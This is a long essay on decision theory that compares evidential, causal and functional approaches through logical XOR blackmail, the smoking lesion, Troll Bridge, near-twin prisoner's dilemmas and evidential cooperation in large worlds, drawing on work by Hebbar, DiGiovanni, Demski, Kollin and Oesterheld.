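Someone with strong evidential intuitions might simply burn the money. Isaacs and Levinstein set out the underlying disagreement in two formulas. They divide the world into downstream factors, *C*, which the agent's act influences, and upstream factors, *K*, by which they mean everything else. With *A* for the act and *u* for the value of the outcome, the formulas are:

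```
evidential:  sum over K of  P(K | A) × [ sum over C of  P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A) ]
causal:      sum over K of  P(K)     × [ sum over C of  P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A) ]
```

The two formulas differ only in that the evidential one uses P(K | A) where the causal one uses P(K). Isaacs and Levinstein observe that FDT also uses the causal formula, but counts everything the agent's decision procedure doesn't influence as upstream. After forgetting, "forget only" corresponds to the evidential formula and "cut and forget" to the causal one. If a shared cause determines both burning and dying, dying belongs to *K*. Then P(K | A) is 0 or 1, P(K) is 0.6, and the formulas give the two sets of figures above.

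Isaacs and Levinstein reject the first formula, but they explain its appeal fairly. To find out how well things would go if you performed an act, you want to consider only worlds where you perform it, and P(K | A) is the probability of *K* in those worlds. In this case, it is also true that every agent with a sound proof lives if it burns the money and dies if it doesn't.

But burning the money seems to be a way of buying good news. The LessWrong user JesseClifton considers this the basic fault of EDT rather than an occasional side effect, and thinks XOR blackmail arguably makes the silliness especially vivid.

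Forgetting is enough to answer the charge of managing the news in the cases of the termite letter and the prisoner's red light. With a shared cause there is nothing to forget, so the charge applies in full. A case like this one is therefore needed to argue that "forget only" still leaves an agent managing the news. Readers who think the earlier mistakes came entirely from updating on the wrong things will want to know why burning the $10 is also a mistake.

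### Two reasons to keep the money

Hebbar gives two reasons for refusing. Under the first, which Hebbar calls logical updatelessness, you keep the $10 because you would have wanted to commit to keeping it before you knew the proof. It doesn't matter that you hadn't adopted updatelessness at the time.

To refuse, the agent needs a standpoint from which it was still uncertain about mathematics. Going back to an earlier time doesn't provide one if the agent's earlier probabilities already gave every theorem probability 1. Isaacs and Levinstein mention cohesive decision theory, which Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010. It tells agents to do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do at the beginning of their lives. But in standard probability theory, a theorem has probability 1 from the start, so an ideal reasoner would know the either-or statement at birth and have no earlier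 standpoint from which to refuse.

The outcome also depends on what the agent believed at that standpoint. If burning and dying seemed unrelated, a policy of burning $10 on finding the proof would cost money and save no one, so the agent would have committed to refusing. If they already seemed linked, an agent that judged policies by conditioning would have committed to paying, because the policy itself would have been evidence of survival. An agent that judged policies by cutting would have committed to refusing, but then cutting explains the refusal. Logical updatelessness therefore explains the refusal by itself only in the first case, where "forget only" also refuses.

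This kind of updatelessness is also difficult in practice. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* calls it one of the central open problems in decision theory and compares it to a limited agent trying to direct a more powerful one. The earlier self that supplies the policy knows less mathematics than the later self that carries it out. In Hebbar's story, the earlier self was also a child who had never considered the question and had made no commitment.

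Hebbar's "small epistemic state" variant is meant to repair that last defect. You might hold that, strictly speaking, you know very little, and that your memories aren't part of what you know. The proof would then be like an entry in a notebook you once wrote. On this view, you were in the ignorant state when you adopted updatelessness as an adult, so your commitment came in time.

This removes the need for an imaginary promise, but the result then depends heavily on where the boundary of the self is drawn. If the proof lies outside, so do the reasons for wanting to be updateless, which the agent also remembers. The variant would need some principle for including those reasons in the self while excluding the theorem. Hebbar warns that the variant may be especially likely to lead to what the post calls the "hydrogen maximization problem". The post doesn't define the term, and JesseClifton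 asked in the comments what the problem was.

The other, much simpler reason to refuse is that burning $10 doesn't cause you to survive. This is the reason for cutting. It doesn't depend on a commitment or an earlier self, so it applies even to an agent born into the problem. It also explains why the money seems wasted even to someone who accepts the proof and expects to die.

The weakness of this reason is that it relies on the arrow being absent. An agent can appeal to it if someone has told the agent how the graph looks, or if the link is imperfect enough for the simple rule to work. With a perfect link, the agent's own probabilities can't support the claim that burning doesn't cause survival under Hebbar's definition. Someone who still finds the claim obvious must have a notion of logical causation that goes beyond patterns of dependence, which Hebbar says are the only part of causation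 that matters to the proposal.

Hebbar doesn't choose among these resolutions, and is very uncertain whether the intuitions behind them are more evidential or more causal.

### Verdicts and reasons

Hebbar's standard is that a decision theory should give the right answer "for the right reason". An agent that keeps its $10 because of a commitment may not meet this standard as well as one that keeps it because burning money doesn't prevent death.

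A commenter on the post agrees with the standard but doubts that Hebbar sticks to it. Hebbar lists cases that cast doubt on CDT, such as its taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and objects each time that CDT does the wrong thing. The commenter would rather ask what it means for a decision to have good consequences, and whether the expected value people want to maximize is causal or evidential.

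DiGiovanni makes the same argument at length in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. Suppose a friend plays a dice game at a casino without being able to work out the odds. The friend says that playing just seemed like the right thing to do, so it makes sense to put a higher probability on winning. The friend has used a conclusion to justify the beliefs that were supposed to support it. DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists do the same when they start from "obviously I should cooperate with my copy" and look for a theory that fits.

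In this argument, a verdict that you should choose an act is a claim that you have decisive reasons for choosing it. Any weight the verdict has comes from those reasons, so it can't add to them. By contrast, a reason such as "if A would certainly cause better consequences than B, prefer A" doesn't obviously rest on anything further. DiGiovanni still uses verdicts to discover possible reasons, but then assesses the reasons by themselves.

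This goes against reflective equilibrium, the widely accepted method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. DiGiovanni accepts moving back and forth between the two as a way of finding reasons, but objects to letting a judgment about a case directly justify a principle, even when everyone admits that the judgment could be wrong.

FDT is one of the theories DiGiovanni criticizes. Cooperating with a copy seems right because the copy is logically guaranteed to do the same, but that sounds like managing the news. FDT avoids this charge by identifying the agent with its algorithm. DiGiovanni doubts that a human being is an algorithm, and thinks many of FDT's supporters adopted this view because it gives the verdict they wanted. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a reader more or less accepts this account of the motive and replies that the intuitions about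 cases are "real damn convincing".

A more careful defence is that a strong intuition may track reasons nobody has put into words. DiGiovanni asks for evidence of this. People can trust a hunch if they have had plenty of feedback on similar questions, or if someone has checked how often their hunches turned out right. DiGiovanni knows of no such track record for verdicts about decision problems, but would take well-designed studies of it seriously.

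If DiGiovanni is right, several arguments on both sides of the debate about cutting are somewhat weaker. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that "good performance" gives very little guidance about which beliefs and decisions are rational, since defining it requires substantive assumptions. That weakens the argument based on agents who burn the money and live. DiGiovanni also suspects that the same reasoning would undermine most attempts to refute a theory by constructing bets that its followers are sure to lose, because such bets show a problem in a pattern of choices without showing what is wrong with any one of them. Abram Demski's argument for conditioning relies on bets of this kind.

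Hebbar's treatment of logical XOR blackmail is closer to DiGiovanni's method than the commenter's complaint suggests. Two of the resolutions have the agent keep its $10, and Hebbar distinguishes them by asking what the "true reason" for keeping it would be. The complaint applies better to the list of cases against CDT. Hebbar concedes that those arguments are correlated, so someone who isn't bothered by one is less likely to be bothered by the others.

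In one case on that list, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy can press a button. If at least two copies press it, the agent gets $1,000. If exactly one does, the agent loses $1. A CDT agent that expects the other copies not to press concludes that pressing would lose it $1, so it doesn't press either. But identical deterministic copies can't act differently, so the agent could never lose the $1. Hebbar finds the CDT agent's behavior totally unreasonable, while admitting that FDT also considers impossible situations, though in ways that seem more reasonable in particular cases.

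Two reasons could explain that reaction, and Hebbar's verdict on the button fits both, but they have different consequences for cutting. One is that an agent shouldn't let an outcome it knows to be impossible count against an act. This would also count against "cut and forget" when a shared cause determines both burning and dying, because the agent then keeps its $10 only by giving weight to combinations it has proved impossible. The other is that the copies all run one algorithm, so an agent that imagines pressing alone has misunderstood what it is choosing. This is an objection to CDT but not to cutting at the algorithm's output.

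## The smoking lesion and Troll Bridge: correlation without influence

Leaving upstream links in place is a mistake only if one of them can mislead the agent. The standard example is the smoking lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980. Logical XOR blackmail turned into this problem once the link between burning the money and dying was imperfect.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of a fatal cancer, compared with 1% for everyone else. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent can't tell whether it has the lesion. It values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

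The EDT agent's probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of two-boxing and the lesion in place of the predisposition to two-box. Smoking therefore has an expected value of $11,000 and refraining $990,000, so the EDT agent refrains. The CDT agent holds the chance of cancer fixed and smokes for the extra $1,000, which almost everyone thinks is right.

The FDT agent smokes too. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion determines which of two algorithms a person runs, one that likes smoking or one that slightly dislikes it. The agent intervenes on the output of the algorithm that likes smoking. If *p* is the probability that the agent has the lesion, this algorithm controls its body with probability *p*, so smoking is worth *p* × $1,000 more in expectation than not smoking.

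No arrow in their graph runs from the lesion to either algorithm's output. A lesion can change which algorithm a body runs, but it can't change what that algorithm outputs, because its output is a mathematical fact. So there is no arrow to cut, and an agent that uses "forget only" on the same node gets the same figures and smokes.

The two options disagree if the agent instead supposes that *its algorithm, whichever that is*, chooses to smoke. This is evidence of the lesion, so an agent that uses "forget only" refrains, while an agent that also cuts will smoke. The verdict therefore depends on how the agent picks out its own algorithm. In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar calls the smoking lesion extremely confusing, partly because the answer may depend on which part of its algorithm the agent identifies with and whether it knows that algorithm. Hebbar takes no position on whether an agent with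 reasonable beliefs could face the problem, whether EDT smokes, or whether EDT is specified well enough to say.

### The tickle defense

Evidentialists usually answer with the tickle defense, which failed against the termite letter but fits this case better. It starts from how the lesion makes people smoke. Presumably it gives them an urge, and an agent can notice an urge before deciding anything. Suppose that feeling the urge raises its probability of having the lesion to 90%. Its chance of survival is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 10.8%. That is bad news, but the agent has already had it, and acting on the urge adds nothing:

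```
smoke:    0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000
refrain:  0.108 × $1,000,000          = $108,000
```

The urge screens off the lesion from the act, so conditioning and cutting give the same answer. Forgetting doesn't change this, because the urge comes causally before the choice and the agent keeps its knowledge of the urge.

Arif Ahmed endorses this defense in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz examines the defense's assumptions that the lesion works through a desire and that the agent knows its desires.

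The philosopher Bas van Fraassen questioned the first by imagining a lesion that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies, and Schwarz agrees, that the agent then chooses only whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the lesion.

The same reply helps with a case that Yudkowsky and Soares consider harder for EDT. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent almost always takes $1, taking $100 is evidence that a ray has hit it, so it takes $1. But the ray changes what the agent's body does without changing what its algorithm outputs. An agent that conditions on the output, as "forget only" requires, has no reason to expect a ray, so it takes the $100.

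Schwarz is more worried about the second assumption. Under decision theory, agents should act on their desires but don't have to know them, and according to many psychological theories, people often don't. Ahmed suggests that deliberating would reveal the desire. Schwarz answers that smoking is still bad news until the agent is certain it will smoke, and by then it can no longer condition on refraining.

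Ahmed also gives an argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose EDT recommends refraining, and you know that if you refrain, it will be because smoking is bad news. Refraining then shows only that you follow EDT, which has nothing to do with the lesion. So smoking isn't bad news, and EDT gives you no reason to refrain.

### Repairing the problem

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They argue that in a population of EDT agents, nobody smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. An EDT agent that believes in the correlation must be living, without knowing it, among people who decide differently. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the problem is unfair to EDT.

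Schwarz's "Smoking Lesion 2" answers this objection. In it, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. So carriers smoke even if they follow EDT. You don't have the gene but don't know that, and you would like to smoke but would much rather avoid cancer. Refraining is excellent evidence that you aren't a carrier, so under EDT you should refrain. Schwarz thinks this is clearly bad advice, though he isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent.

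Demski built a similar case with robots. Half of them value smoking at +10, and the other half value it at −1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot uses its preferences in its calculations, but the part of it that holds beliefs has no access to them. The robots occasionally act at random, so a few of each kind always smoke.

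If smoke-lovers never smoked deliberately, smoking would not be evidence that the hunter was coming, so they would have good reason to smoke. If they all smoked, it would be strong evidence, and they would stop. EDT robots therefore settle on smoking some of the time. When random smoking is rare, smoke-lovers end up smoking about one and a half times as often as the others. They give up nearly all of their +10s, and the hunter destroys them anyway. CDT robots that love smoking simply smoke. Updatelessness doesn't help, because the robots have no earlier, less informed standpoint to reason from.

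Demski concedes that this is a bad way to design a robot. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* suggests a general reason such cases fail to persuade: the agent should smoke if the tickle defense applies and has no real choice if it doesn't.

An agent that knows this little about itself can also lose by cutting. Demski imagines a football fan who can never remember which team is his favorite, but who almost always picks its merchandise on impulse. Suppose he is looking at mugs for four teams. The right mug is worth $20 to him, a wrong one would annoy him as much as losing $20, and his impulse is right 95% of the time. If he conditions on buying the mug he reaches for, he expects to gain $18. If he cuts the link between his loyalty and his choice, he discards his only useful information, which comes from the same kind of upstream link that misled the robots. Each mug then has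 only a one in four chance of being right, so he expects to lose $10 by buying one and buys nothing.

### Troll Bridge

Better introspection would help the robots and the football fan. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons in such a system has a gap in its self-knowledge that it can't close. *Troll Bridge*, a post by Demski about results by MIRI researcher Sam Eisenstat, uses this gap to build a logical counterpart of the smoking lesion.

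An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than exploding:

```
cross, and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent:  −10
cross, and Peano arithmetic is consistent:    +10
don't cross:                                    0
```

The agent searches Peano arithmetic for proofs of what each act would yield and takes the act with the best proven result. It crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing yields 0 or more. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

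1. Suppose that B has a proof and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Since it crossed, it must have found a proof that crossing yields 0 or +10. Peano arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing, which amounts to proving that the agent doesn't cross.
3. Peano arithmetic can also check the agent's search and prove that it does cross. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10, as B says.
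5. So if B has a proof, B is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves B.

The agent finds the proof of B, compares −10 with 0, and stays off the bridge. The mathematics is essentially the same as in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, with crossing replacing the act that yields 10 or 0.

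An agent that acts only on proofs could hardly have crossed, since it can't prove that its logic is consistent. Demski objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode. In a second version, the agent uses probabilities, and this odd reasoning looks like a plain mistake. The agent gives probability zero to anything it can refute. If it ever gives an act probability zero, it performs that act, which is called the "chicken rule". Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected value, and stays put in a tie. The chicken rule guarantees that the agent can condition on both acts, as long as its logic is consistent. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

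The proof runs as before. If B has a proof, the agent expects −10 from crossing, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and then the bridge explodes. By Löb's theorem, B has a proof. The stakes don't matter, so the agent would give up a prize of 10 even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, and even if it were nearly certain that its logic was consistent.

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
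| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden condition | A lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Act it leads to | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm it leads to | Cancer | An explosion |
| Why an agent that conditions holds back | Smoking is evidence of the lesion | Crossing implies the inconsistency |

Demski considers this "the real smoking lesion". The consistency of arithmetic, unlike an artery, is a mathematical fact, so it can be upstream of an algorithm's output.

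### What cutting and forgetting would do at the bridge

If the consistency of an agent's logic is upstream of its action node, "cut and forget" erases the arrow from consistency to action. Let *r* be the probability the agent assigns to its logic being inconsistent. Crossing is then worth 10 × (1 − *r*) − 10 × *r* = 10 − 20*r*, so the agent crosses whenever *r* is below one half. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* explains that any theory with a separate notion of counterfactuals can block the proof in this way. Such an agent can have a proof that crossing yields −10 and still expect crossing to go well, so crossing no longer shows that something is wrong with the agent.

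This conflicts with Demski's betting argument against letting counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. He proposes that the agent calculate the two separately, but so that they agree in every situation it actually faces. For example, both expectations might be +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. They would then differ only inside the proof, where the agent supposes that B has been proved. This difference makes the proof fail, so the agent never faces a situation where the two differ, and nobody can bet against the disagreement. Demski had not yet constructed a theory that guarantees this agreement.

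Plain conditioning fails at the bridge, but it is less clear that "forget only" does. B amounts to "either the agent doesn't cross, or it gets −10", so its truth depends on what the agent does, like that of the either-or statement in logical XOR blackmail. If the agent draws B as a node downstream of its choice, it forgets B before comparing the acts, and crosses if the bridge looked safe beforehand. The proof of B then fails too, because a proof of B no longer stops the agent from crossing.

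But this requires a workable way to forget a theorem. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* proposed letting the agent roll its beliefs back to a point before it found the proof. Demski replied that an agent restored exactly to its earlier state would find the proof again. Marking that line of thought as forbidden may reveal what the agent was supposed to forget. Stopping early doesn't work well either, because the proof is so short that an agent that stops before reaching it may not have thought long enough to have sensible beliefs about anything.

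### Is crossing the right choice?

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* finds the lesson of Troll Bridge unclear, and several commenters on Demski's post doubt that the agent makes a mistake. One restates its reasoning so that it sounds sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved my own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so I had better not cross. Another points out that anyone who knows the agent's source code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but still thinks the agent shouldn't reason about itself this way while deciding.

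Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves. The player rejects this winning move, reasoning that only bad players give up their queen and that a bad player would bungle the rest. When pressed, Demski conceded that a dumb-looking move can be good evidence of dumb moves to come. He still rejects calling a move dumb *only* because you expect to play badly after making it. He can imagine deciding that the proof-based agent is sane, since it has an independent reason to stay put. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, and he thinks its reasoning is circular.

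According to Demski, the main question is whether an agent can reasonably regard its choice as controlling whether arithmetic is consistent. Some defenders of the proof-based theory say it can, and that the troll is therefore unfair. For "cut and forget", the question is which way the arrow between the choice and consistency points. If consistency is downstream of the choice, cutting does not remove the link, and the agent does not cross the bridge.

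### Agents that learn which way the arrows point

Demski had earlier compared two agents that learn about their choices from experience. Both get their probabilities from a logical inductor, a market-like algorithm for mathematical uncertainty, and both sometimes "explore" by taking an act they don't expect to take. The evidential agent judges an act by conditioning on taking it, and the causal agent by conditioning on taking it *while exploring*, much as a scientist relies on a randomized trial. Both keep all their observations, so neither forgets.

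One would expect the first agent to one-box and to pay in XOR blackmail, and the second to do neither. Instead, the two behaved alike:

| | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect predictor | Both one-box | Both pay |
| Fallible predictor | Both two-box | Both refuse |

Demski proved two of these results, one for each agent, and reported the rest without proof. In the first, the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses the same logical inductor as the evidential agent and fills the opaque box with a probability equal to its estimate that the agent will one-box. The agent gradually learns this estimate. Its act then gives it no further evidence about the box's contents, so it takes both boxes. This is the tickle defense again, with the agent knowing its own policy instead of its urge.

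In the second, a perfect predictor sends the XOR letter to the causal agent. When the agent explored after receiving the letter, there was a disaster whenever it refused to pay and none when it paid. To the agent, paying therefore seems to prevent disasters, so it pays.

(Demski later noticed an exception. If disasters are much rarer than exploration, the letter comes mostly when the agent is going to pay. An agent that received it would therefore be nearly certain of paying, and if its rule for exploring is to do the opposite of whatever it is too sure of, it refuses. Demski calls this a good result for a "bonkers" reason.)

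Demski draws a "law of logical causality" from such cases: if conditioning on an event changes the probability an agent gives to its own act, the agent must treat that event as downstream of the act. The idea is that an agent that knows its own policy has already screened off whatever influenced that policy. Anything that still provides information about the act must therefore provide information the agent lacks, as a perfect predictor's prediction would. Once the agent knows its own leanings, the lesion provides no further information about the act, so it can stay upstream.

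If the law is right, cutting hardly matters for an agent that knows its own policy. Cutting changes nothing for upstream facts that are screened off, and the agent redraws any that are still informative as downstream, which leaves no arrow to cut. In logical XOR blackmail with a perfect link, the agent would have to treat the shared cause as downstream of burning the $10, so it would burn the money under both "cut and forget" and "forget only". With an imperfect link, an agent that already knew how inclined it was to burn money would keep the $10 under both.

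Demski describes the law as far from watertight. Its claim that the two approaches agree also assumes that the world treats an act the same way whether the agent chose it deliberately or was exploring. A troll can violate this assumption by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. According to Demski, an exploring agent built on a logical inductor might then cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points on each trip, until one day it finds the proof and never crosses again. The law doesn't help this agent, because whether its logic is consistent affects how likely it is to cross. The law therefore makes it treat consistency as downstream of its choice, and an agent that cuts keeps the link that stops it from crossing.

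## Near-twins and distant strangers: cooperation that rests on correlation

In the last few problems, keeping upstream links mostly led agents to make mistakes, such as burning money, giving up harmless cigarettes and staying off safe bridges. The main argument for keeping them comes from cooperation problems, where an agent that cuts these links can lose a great deal.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their paper with the simplest of these. An agent and its psychological twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way. The agent's payoffs are:

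| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent sees that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever its twin does, so it defects. Its twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of box B. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

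In the logical causal graph, a single action node determines what both twins do. Nothing is upstream of that node, and the agent hasn't observed anything downstream of it. Under all four of Hebbar's options, the agent therefore compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates. Cutting starts to matter when the other player is similar to the agent but not an exact twin.

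### Almost the same algorithm

Sylvester Kollin's *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that real agents, with limited computing power, only approximate an ideal decision theory. For example, they might sample some possible outcomes or use rules of thumb when a planning problem is too hard. Two agents will rarely do this in exactly the same way. Their algorithms' outputs are then two different mathematical facts, so the graph needs a node for each. Kollin puts the ideal theory above both nodes, with an arrow to each, and assumes that the two approximations are independent once the theory's recommendation is fixed.

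Kollin doesn't give numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose each approximation agrees with the ideal theory 90% of the time, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the ideal theory recommends cooperation. The two players then make the same choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

```
Forget only
cooperate:  0.82 × $1,000,000                     = $820,000
defect:     0.82 × $1,000 + 0.18 × $1,001,000     = $181,000

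Cut and forget
cooperate:  0.5 × $1,000,000                      = $500,000
defect:     0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000       = $501,000
```

Under "forget only", the agent's choice is evidence about the ideal theory and therefore about the other player's choice, so the agent cooperates. Under "cut and forget", the agent erases the arrow from the ideal theory to its own output. The other player's chance of cooperating then stays at 50% whatever the agent chooses, so the agent defects for the extra $1,000. If the other player also cuts, it defects too, and they both miss out on nearly a million dollars.

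The correlation can be much weaker than this. If *m* is the probability that the other player matches the agent's choice, whichever it is, an agent that only forgets cooperates when

`m × $1,000,000 > m × $1,000 + (1 − m) × $1,001,000,  so  m > 0.5005`

With the ideal theory's recommendation at even odds, each approximation has to agree with it only about 51.6% of the time.

An agent that cuts can still cooperate if it isn't sure that the two algorithms differ. Let *s* be the chance that both players run the very same algorithm, in which case a single node settles both acts. Otherwise the other player cooperates with some fixed probability *c*:

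```
cooperate:  s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × c × $1,000,000
defect:     s × $1,000     + (1 − s) × (c × $1,000,000 + $1,000)
```

Cooperating is better by $1,000,000 × *s* − $1,000, whatever *c* may be, so the agent cooperates when *s* is above 0.001.

Both requirements come from the same condition. Either agent gives up $1,000 by cooperating, for a chance at $1,000,000, so it cooperates if its choice raises the other player's chance of cooperating by more than one in a thousand. That increase is *m* − (1 − *m*) for an agent that conditions and *s* for an agent that cuts. Both thresholds are low only because $1,000 is so small compared with $1,000,000. If defecting gained $100,000 instead, *m* would have to be above 0.55 and *s* above 0.1.

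### Is one chance in a thousand available?

Kollin considers this way out for agents that cut, but thinks the chance is too small. There are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, and the slightest difference between two of them breaks the link. As a rough illustration, ten independent yes-or-no design decisions, each equally likely to go either way, give 1,024 possible algorithms, which already puts *s* just below 0.001.

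Designers don't make these decisions at random, so two agents from the same workshop might share all ten. But sharing a program may not be enough for cooperation. As *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out, an FDT agent intervenes only on what the theory recommends to agents with exactly its own prior beliefs, graph and history of observations. Two prisoners with different memories have different histories of observations.

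Kollin compares this with a CDT agent that regards any perfect physical duplicate of itself as itself. Such an agent would cooperate with its duplicate, but not if the duplicate's room were a slightly different colour. Kollin wouldn't count this cooperation in CDT's favour, and thinks that FDT's cooperation with exact copies deserves no more credit. (Kollin allows that a match between algorithms is somewhat likelier, because an algorithm leaves out most of the physical detail.)

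Yudkowsky and Soares give a partial answer with their example of two calculators. They write that if a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, the dependence between the two is weaker but doesn't disappear. The outputs of two calculators with different designs still depend on the same sum, even if a cosmic ray occasionally makes one of them display the wrong digit. This covers a twin that runs the agent's algorithm and sometimes slips, because the twin's act is then downstream of the agent's own node, so cutting doesn't remove the link. It also covers a predictor who approximates the agent's own approximation, which is why Kollin thinks an agent that cuts might still one-box against her.

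It doesn't obviously cover two agents that each approximate some third thing. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares say an FDT agent cooperates because the other player runs the same algorithm or "a close approximation" of it. Kollin finds no explanation there of why a close approximation would be enough.

Kollin considers the objection that both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, including the textbook prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. One node for "the ideal theory in easy cases" would then determine both acts. Kollin answers that the agents would have to draw the line between easy and hard cases in exactly the same place. On Kollin's view, a node stands for a whole table of situations and acts, so two tables that differ in a single row are different nodes. An agent with more computing power would also handle more cases exactly,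 and real decisions are rarely easy.

Requiring identical tables seems too strict. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma could intervene on only the row it is using, and that row could be the same for both players even if their tables differed elsewhere. Kollin doubts that this works outside idealized problems, because real situations may vary continuously, with no natural division into rows, and a limited agent may not be able to survey them all. This objection seems right for two people negotiating over a border or a salary, but it is less convincing for a problem simple enough to fit in a four-cell table.

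Agents might also converge on a standard way to approximate. People who can't communicate often settle on an option that stands out, known as a "Schelling point", and some method of approximation might be one. Kollin finds this plausible but thinks it favors conditioning over cutting. Rough convergence raises *m*, which is all an agent needs if it conditions, whereas an agent that cuts needs the methods to be identical. To match a weaker partner exactly, a more powerful agent would have to give up some accuracy.

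Conditioning doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Kollin notes that agents with little computing power may approximate so badly that they overlook the correlation. Others may refine a few simple principles over time and end up only weakly correlated if they started from different ones. Most real dilemmas also give the two players different payoffs, which weakens the link under both options. An agent can partly repair this by choosing a policy for both roles, as if it didn't know which one it had.

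Kollin takes it as basic that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent, and does not say that an agent who cuts and then defects makes a mistake by its own standards. Anyone who agrees with DiGiovanni that a verdict about a case can't justify a theory will want a further reason.

### Moving the action node

A commenter on Kollin's post questions whether the two outputs have to be separate nodes. On this view, people add logical nodes to a model because the nodes help them predict what happens when they make decisions. Agents who care about different things may reasonably draw different nodes, and nobody can determine the right ones from a program's history.

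If so, an agent could put its action node one level higher, at "what agents who reason roughly like this do". Suppose that each player follows this node 90% of the time, as each followed the ideal theory before. The agent erases any arrows into the higher node and compares its two settings:

```
"cooperate":  0.81 × $1,000,000 + 0.09 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000  = $900,100
"defect":     0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.09 × $1,001,000 + 0.81 × $1,000  = $100,900
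```

The agent now cooperates with its near-twin even though it cuts. The middle term in each line covers the case where the agent defects and the other player cooperates. In the first line this happens because the agent slips, and in the second because the other player slips.

Kollin considers a related proposal. Agents know that their approximations derive from the ideal theory, so each could act as though it were choosing what that theory recommends, which would give it partial influence over the other. Kollin thinks both would end up defecting. Each agent pictures itself as an ideal reasoner playing against an approximator. It expects the approximator to picture itself as an ideal reasoner playing against an equal, and therefore to cooperate. So it defects to take advantage of that cooperation.

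The regress arises because each agent models itself and its opponent separately. An agent that assigns both players to one node avoids the regress, but only by assuming in advance that they count as a single chooser. It would need a principle for deciding which agents count as part of that chooser. Without one, it could move the node even higher, to its upbringing or its genes, and then avoid cigarettes in order to "choose" not to have a lesion.

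### Cooperation with distant agents

Near-twins are rare on Earth, and people usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choices provide. The argument would matter much more if there were a vast number of similar agents whom nobody could observe.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and reply without consulting each other. Anyone who answers "C" adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, and anyone who answers "D" adds $5 to their own. Each person gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects, while a lone defector gets $43. Hofstadter told the participants that he chose them because they think alike about such problems, and he called cooperating on those grounds "superrationality".

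If one participant's choice to cooperate raises each other participant's chance of cooperating by *d*, then cooperating brings an expected gain of $38 × *d* and costs $5, so it is worthwhile only if *d* is above 0.13. With 2,000 participants on the same terms, *d* only has to be above 0.00125, so a large enough group can make up for a very weak correlation.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) applies this to the whole universe, which may be large enough to contain many agents who think about such problems much as people here do. *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes ECL as cooperation between similar agents with different values in causally disconnected places. One agent's cooperation is evidence that others cooperate too, and everyone can gain from the exchange.

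Oesterheld gives the example of an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with very little of it left. The agent can either reduce suffering slightly further, which is worth 1 to its own values, or foster a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to the values of certain distant agents. One of those distant agents cares about art and interesting things, has plenty of both, and lives in a world full of suffering that it could easily relieve. Each of these two agents can do a lot for the other's values while giving up little of what it values itself. If the suffering-reducer is generous, it has reason to expect that the art lover will be generous too.

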